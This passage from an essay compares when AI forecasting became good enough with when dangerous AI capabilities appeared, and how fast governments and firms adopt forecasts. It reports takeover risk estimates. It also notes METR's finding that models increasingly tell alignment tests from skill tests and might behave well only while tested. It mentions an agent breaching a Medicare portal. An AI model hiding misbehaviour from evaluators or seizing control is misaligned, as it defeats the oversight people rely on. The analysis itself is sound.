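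At double the pace, the roughly six-month lead from a good forecasting scaffold shrinks to three months of calendar time.

### Taking and holding power

AI takeover, the largest danger on the list, hasn't happened. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In a lecture in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems run things as people do now, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

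None of the incidents above comes close to that. The Medicare agent copied or read some files, and OpenAI could still halt its own training runs. But tests might miss early signs of the ability. The METR notes also report that recent models can increasingly tell tests of their alignment (whether they behave as people intend) from tests of their skill. A model that recognises an alignment test could behave well only during the test.

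Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, later put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slows down (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He put the chance of a takeover over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*, 2026). A steady 10% a year would come to 27% over three years, so the higher figure must reflect rising risk, inaction by companies, or both.

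His evidence includes the recent mathematical results and METR's findings. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the Toronto audience the field's direction had been "extremely alarming over the last three to six months". But there is no record of past takeovers to check an estimate like 10% against.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he estimated about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

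These forecasts cover different events. The chance of a takeover should be lower than the chance of an AI better than every expert, because such an AI might be well-behaved or people might keep it contained. The closest comparison is between Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and Erdil's one in five chance of something similar within about two years. Christiano and Erdil do disagree, but much less than "three years" and "2040" suggest.

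### The gaps in months

The table subtracts the date of each forecasting threshold from the date of each danger, before allowing for uptake time. A positive number means the forecasting skill came first. For beating the public, the table uses October 2025, the date of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on it. Where something hasn't happened yet, the table counts to December 2026.

| Danger | Better than the public (October 2025) | Parity on dataset questions (May 2026) | Parity overall (July 2026) | Reliable causal advice (not yet) |
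|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions against biological weapons (May 2025) | −5 | −12 | −14 | −19 or worse |
| Jump in exploiting software flaws (April 2026) | +6 | −1 | −3 | −8 or worse |
| Agent breaks into a government portal (June 2026) | +8 | +1 | −1 | −6 or worse |
| Expert-level persuasion (June 2026) | +8 | +1 | −1 | −6 or worse |
| AI research at about twice its earlier pace (October 2026) | +12 | +5 | +3 | −2 or worse |
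| Taking and holding power (not yet) | At least +14 | At least +7 | At least +5 | Unknown |

If "good enough" only means forecasting better than the public, AI reached that level before every danger except the biological one. If it means giving good advice on what to do, it is already too late for five of the six dangers. If it means parity overall, AI forecasting got there after the jump in hacking, at about the same time as the agent incidents and the persuasion result, and before the measured doubling in the speed of research.

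The gaps of one month are too small to interpret, and some larger ones depend on which dates are used. GPT-4.5, the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025, had been available since February. If February is used as the date when AI overtook the public, the gap for biological precautions changes from −5 to +3 months. If the Medicare breach is dated by its disclosure in September, the gap for overall parity changes from −1 to +2, although a warning would have had to come before the breach itself.

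A single model can change the gap by months, as Mythos did for hacking. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of trend, so on the old trend AI would have reached the same skill around November 2026. The gap for overall parity would then have been +4 months instead of −3, with forecasting first. Epoch AI's interval for Mythos's lead, 3 to 13 months, gives a range of 0 to +10. A government planning in 2025 could have extrapolated both trends correctly, expected good forecasts to come first or at about the same time, and still got the order wrong.

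AI gets quick feedback on hacking, and its ability to hack came well before any ability to take power. This fits the view that capability bundling applies more to takeover than to hacking, but six dangerous capabilities with only approximate dates are too few to test that view.

A negative gap means AI forecasts were too late to warn of a danger's first appearance, though they can still help with what follows. For example, a ministry could use a forecaster that became good in July 2026 to estimate which kinds of organisation attackers will target once models like Mythos are widely available. A positive gap doesn't mean anyone received a warning. ForecastBench's questions are mostly about other subjects, and in Epoch AI's survey people underestimated AI's progress on the hacking benchmark more than on any other.

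For takeover, the gap is still growing. On Christiano's numbers, there is about a 10% chance that the gap for overall parity will be 16 months or less, counting from July 2026 to November 2027. If companies take no proactive steps, there is a nearly even chance that it will be 40 months or less. If taking power required full automation, Erdil's median date would make the gap more than 13 years. Reliable causal advice would have to arrive within this same uncertain period to come before takeover, and its date is at least as hard to predict.

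## How quickly forecasts and AI advice reach decisions

Uptake time, U, varies greatly between users. A trader can act on a good forecast within minutes, but American intelligence agencies had their own prediction market for ten years and hardly used it. U also depends on what counts as uptake, since it is much easier to get one official to read a forecast before a meeting than to get an institution to consult forecasts routinely.

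### Forecasts that governments already had

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies began a prediction market on their classified network, where staff bet points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council took charge of getting the forecasts into reports, then handed the job back to the research agency that had helped start the market. That agency decided running a permanent service was outside its remit, and funding ran out in 2020. U for routine use was therefore more than ten years, because the market closed before its forecasts were used routinely.

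It's less certain that the market forecasts officials were ignoring were better than the intelligence reports. Few intelligence reports state probabilities, so the study that compared them with the market had five analysts read the reports and estimate the probability each one implied. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) disputes that this showed the market was more accurate.

Britain started Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats and spies forecasting events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or the retreat of Arctic sea ice. In the tournament's first year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts. They included staff from 41 government departments, according to The Economist. These figures are weak evidence of how many decision-makers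 read the forecasts. The head of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting workshops for governments, writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that the UK has since closed its internal forecasting market, presumably meaning Cosmic Bazaar.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the American policy research organisation RAND, has also ended. Its archive holds 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. RAND's (2024) review of the programme's impact lists contributions to research on Russian disinformation, Chinese chipmaking and African security. That research might later inform policy, but the review names no decision that the forecasts changed.

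Companies have a similar record. Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs have all tried prediction markets, but Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that most organisations that tried them stopped. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Norway's defence research institute ran a three-year forecasting tournament for less than half the cost of one researcher's work for a year.

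### What got in the way

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 American officials who knew the intelligence market or the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. They asked how new forecasting programmes could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. An answer could count under more than one obstacle. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether AI would remove the obstacle.

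| Obstacle | Share of officials | Would AI forecasts remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Mostly not |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% | Partly |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | Largely |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Yes |
| Unexplained methods | 8% | Largely |

Citing the market offered analysts little benefit and carried some risk. The market gave junior staff's views the same weight as senior staff's, and its records made it easy to see who had been wrong. No office was responsible for getting people to use it. An AI forecaster would leave most of these incentives unchanged, and senior specialists may resent software as much as they would a group of junior staff.

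AI could do more about officials' lack of interest, because it can answer the specific question an official has and explain its reasoning. But many officials don't have a specific question in mind. The Swift Centre's head reports that people building AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, keep finding that users would rather have help deciding which issues to worry about. The Economist notes that policymakers are drawn to big, vague questions whose answers nobody can score.

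Ignoring a more precise probability can also be sensible. One official told Samotin and colleagues that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. For example, a £10 million precaution that would prevent a £200 million loss is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%, so both forecasts lead to the same decision. A forecast matters to a decision only when it could move the probability across such a threshold.

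The officials most often suggested a senior champion with money who would ask to see the forecasts, giving analysts a reason to include them. Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that this would make forecasting a formality. Most interviewees had earlier links to forecasting projects, so officials in general may be less keen.

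### Experiments with AI help

People use AI advice as soon as they have it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this, which is now old. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean in December. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect past frequencies. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

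Average error was 24% lower than in the control group with the good assistant and 28% lower with the bad one, but this difference wasn't significant. One question, about Bitcoin, strongly affected the comparison. Without it, error was 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the bad one.

People apparently didn't just copy the bad assistant. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, but its users did about as well as the control group on that question and somewhat worse on the rouble's exchange rate. But Schoenegger and colleagues removed the most extreme errors before comparing the groups, which may have hidden some people who copied a wild answer.

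A later experiment found more harm. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict chipmaker Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to one another. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while the other group became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Because everyone forecast the same share price, the result on accuracy may depend partly on how that price happened to move. The rise in confidence is more worrying because it didn't depend on the share price.

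Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how people combine advice from several sources. The 69 participants played a city manager, made a first estimate, saw numerical advice and then gave a final answer. When the advice came from two AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. A minister who did the same would move from a 10% chance of an attack to about 30% if both systems estimated 40%.

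In rounds where getting advice from one of the systems took an extra step, some participants never tried to get it and others tried but failed. Officials in an institution face many more steps to get a forecast. Most of U therefore probably comes before anyone sees the forecast, while the institution is buying the tool, approving it and getting its output into the papers that decision-makers read.

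Liu and Sinchaisri also tested having an adviser offset bad advice from another source. If the right answer is 50 and another AI gives 60, the adviser can give 40 so that the two average to 50. This reduced participants' errors on average. But a forecaster that did this would mislead anyone who saw only its number, and its published record would no longer show its actual estimates.

These experiments test individuals over minutes. A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform said in the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that they knew of no randomised trials of how organisations use forecasts, but were working on one.

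### Who uses AI forecasts now

The clearest users of AI forecasts in 2026 are firms that trade on forecasts from their own systems, as Preseen and FutureSearch say they do. These firms act on forecasts quickly because the people who build the system also make the trades.

Evidence from AI companies and governments is weaker. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that its work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling their models and reached senior US national security officials. Most details are confidential, the Institute depends on funders believing such claims, and much of the work used human rather than AI forecasts. A sceptic replied that the companies would probably have acted the same without it.

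In one public example, human forecasts influenced spending by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute says these findings helped inspire the funder's call for better benchmarks, and the call cites the tournament.

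*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave AI models the plans that researchers register before running an economic study and asked how large the effect would be. The models predicted average effects well and gave wider ranges where effects were harder to predict. Funders may soon be able to use such forecasts to choose between programmes before paying for a trial, although the paper presents this only as a possibility and doesn't describe anyone doing it.

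Governments do adopt AI for other analysis. Britain's trade department says in *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* that its AI-enabled platform has informed major policy decisions. But official tools can disappear quickly. Global Government Forum reports in *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* that the UK technology department has closed Redbox, which helped civil servants prepare briefings and was part of a set of tools launched in January 2025.

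### Two expectations about AI forecasts

Scott Alexander gives several reasons on Astral Codex Ten why AI forecasts might spread faster than human ones did. They are much cheaper, quicker to get, and easier to explain to colleagues. People who find it absurd for a person to give a candidate an 11% chance may accept the same number from a machine, because they expect machines to be precise. An AI product can also build a reputation that all its users can rely on, whereas few people can hire a well-known forecaster like Nate Silver.

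The Institute's chief executive adds that officials could let an AI read confidential documents, which matters a great deal to them. But a government has to approve a system before giving it secrets, and approval takes time. The chief executive also says that AI makes enough forecasts for users to check its accuracy quickly.

Alexander is pessimistic about policy all the same, because governments keep many policies that no honest expert supports, and he sees little reason why one more expert should change that. He also notices clever people posting false claims that a quick check with a chatbot would have corrected. He hopes a run of very good calls might slowly build a habit of trusting AI judgement, but he expects this to take many years.

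These expectations fit different users. Someone arguing online loses nothing by being wrong, while a trader who ignores a better forecast loses money. Officials are somewhere in between, and they often have reason to keep quiet about a forecast that contradicts their minister. Cheap AI forecasts should therefore spread quickly where users bear the losses from their own mistakes or lack information. They will spread slowly where a forecast threatens a budget, a product launch or somebody's standing, and warnings about AI often threaten all three.

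### What early preparation could save

Forethought proposes getting interfaces, demand and institutions ready before the models are good enough. How much time this saves depends on which delays people can deal with in advance.

A government office that wants AI forecasts and has a senior sponsor might take 12 to 24 months to start using them. This estimate allows six months for procurement, three to six for security approval, and three to twelve for trials and training. The procurement figure comes from the experience of the Swift Centre's head, who needed six months of funding just to get through procurement for training workshops. Software that reads secret documents is unlikely to be quicker. The other figures are guesses.

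The office could use an older model to finish procurement early, along with most of the security work and training. When a better model arrived, the office would still have to test it and perhaps get it approved. Preparing this way might save 6 to 12 months, provided the contract lets the office change models without starting again. That makes the 14-month saving in the earlier invented example look optimistic, but it is still at least comparable to the lead from a good forecasting scaffold, estimated earlier at 4 to 9 months.

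Preparation saves little time for a trading firm, which has hardly any delay to remove, or for a minister who doesn't want the answer. It is also wasted if the programme closes before the better model arrives, which may happen, judging by Redbox and the human forecasting programmes. A permanent owner and budget may therefore help more than a better interface, since only 8% of the American officials mentioned difficulty of use.

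### Estimates by type of user

The estimates below treat uptake as complete once a user regularly acts on the forecasts. The last column measures time from July 2026, when AI reached parity on ForecastBench, and assumes no special preparation.

| User | Uptake time | Regular use begins |
|---|---|---|
| Trading and investment firms | 0–3 months | July to October 2026 |
| AI companies | 1–6 months | August 2026 to January 2027 |
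| Grantmakers and research organisations | 3–12 months | October 2026 to July 2027 |
| Government office with a willing sponsor | 12–24 months | July 2027 to July 2028 |
| Ministers and intelligence agencies, as routine | 3 to more than 10 years | July 2029 or later |

The first and last rows have the most evidence. The figure for AI companies is low because they own the models and their staff are used to working with numbers, but it applies only to forecasts they have no reason to resist. The figure for grantmakers assumes that they can buy a tool without a long tender but still decide on grants in rounds. The lower end of the last row allows for AI being cheaper and better known than the forecasting crowds that officials ignored.

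All five rows concern short-range forecasts. AI doesn't yet give reliable advice on what to do, so U hasn't begun for advice. It will probably be longer than for forecasts, because users can't check a record of good advice as easily.

A disaster could make governments adopt new sources of forecasts and advice much faster. One of the American officials said that it usually takes "a real big mess or problem like a 9/11" before people look for other sources. Sources adopted after a disaster would come too late to warn of it, though they might help with the next one.
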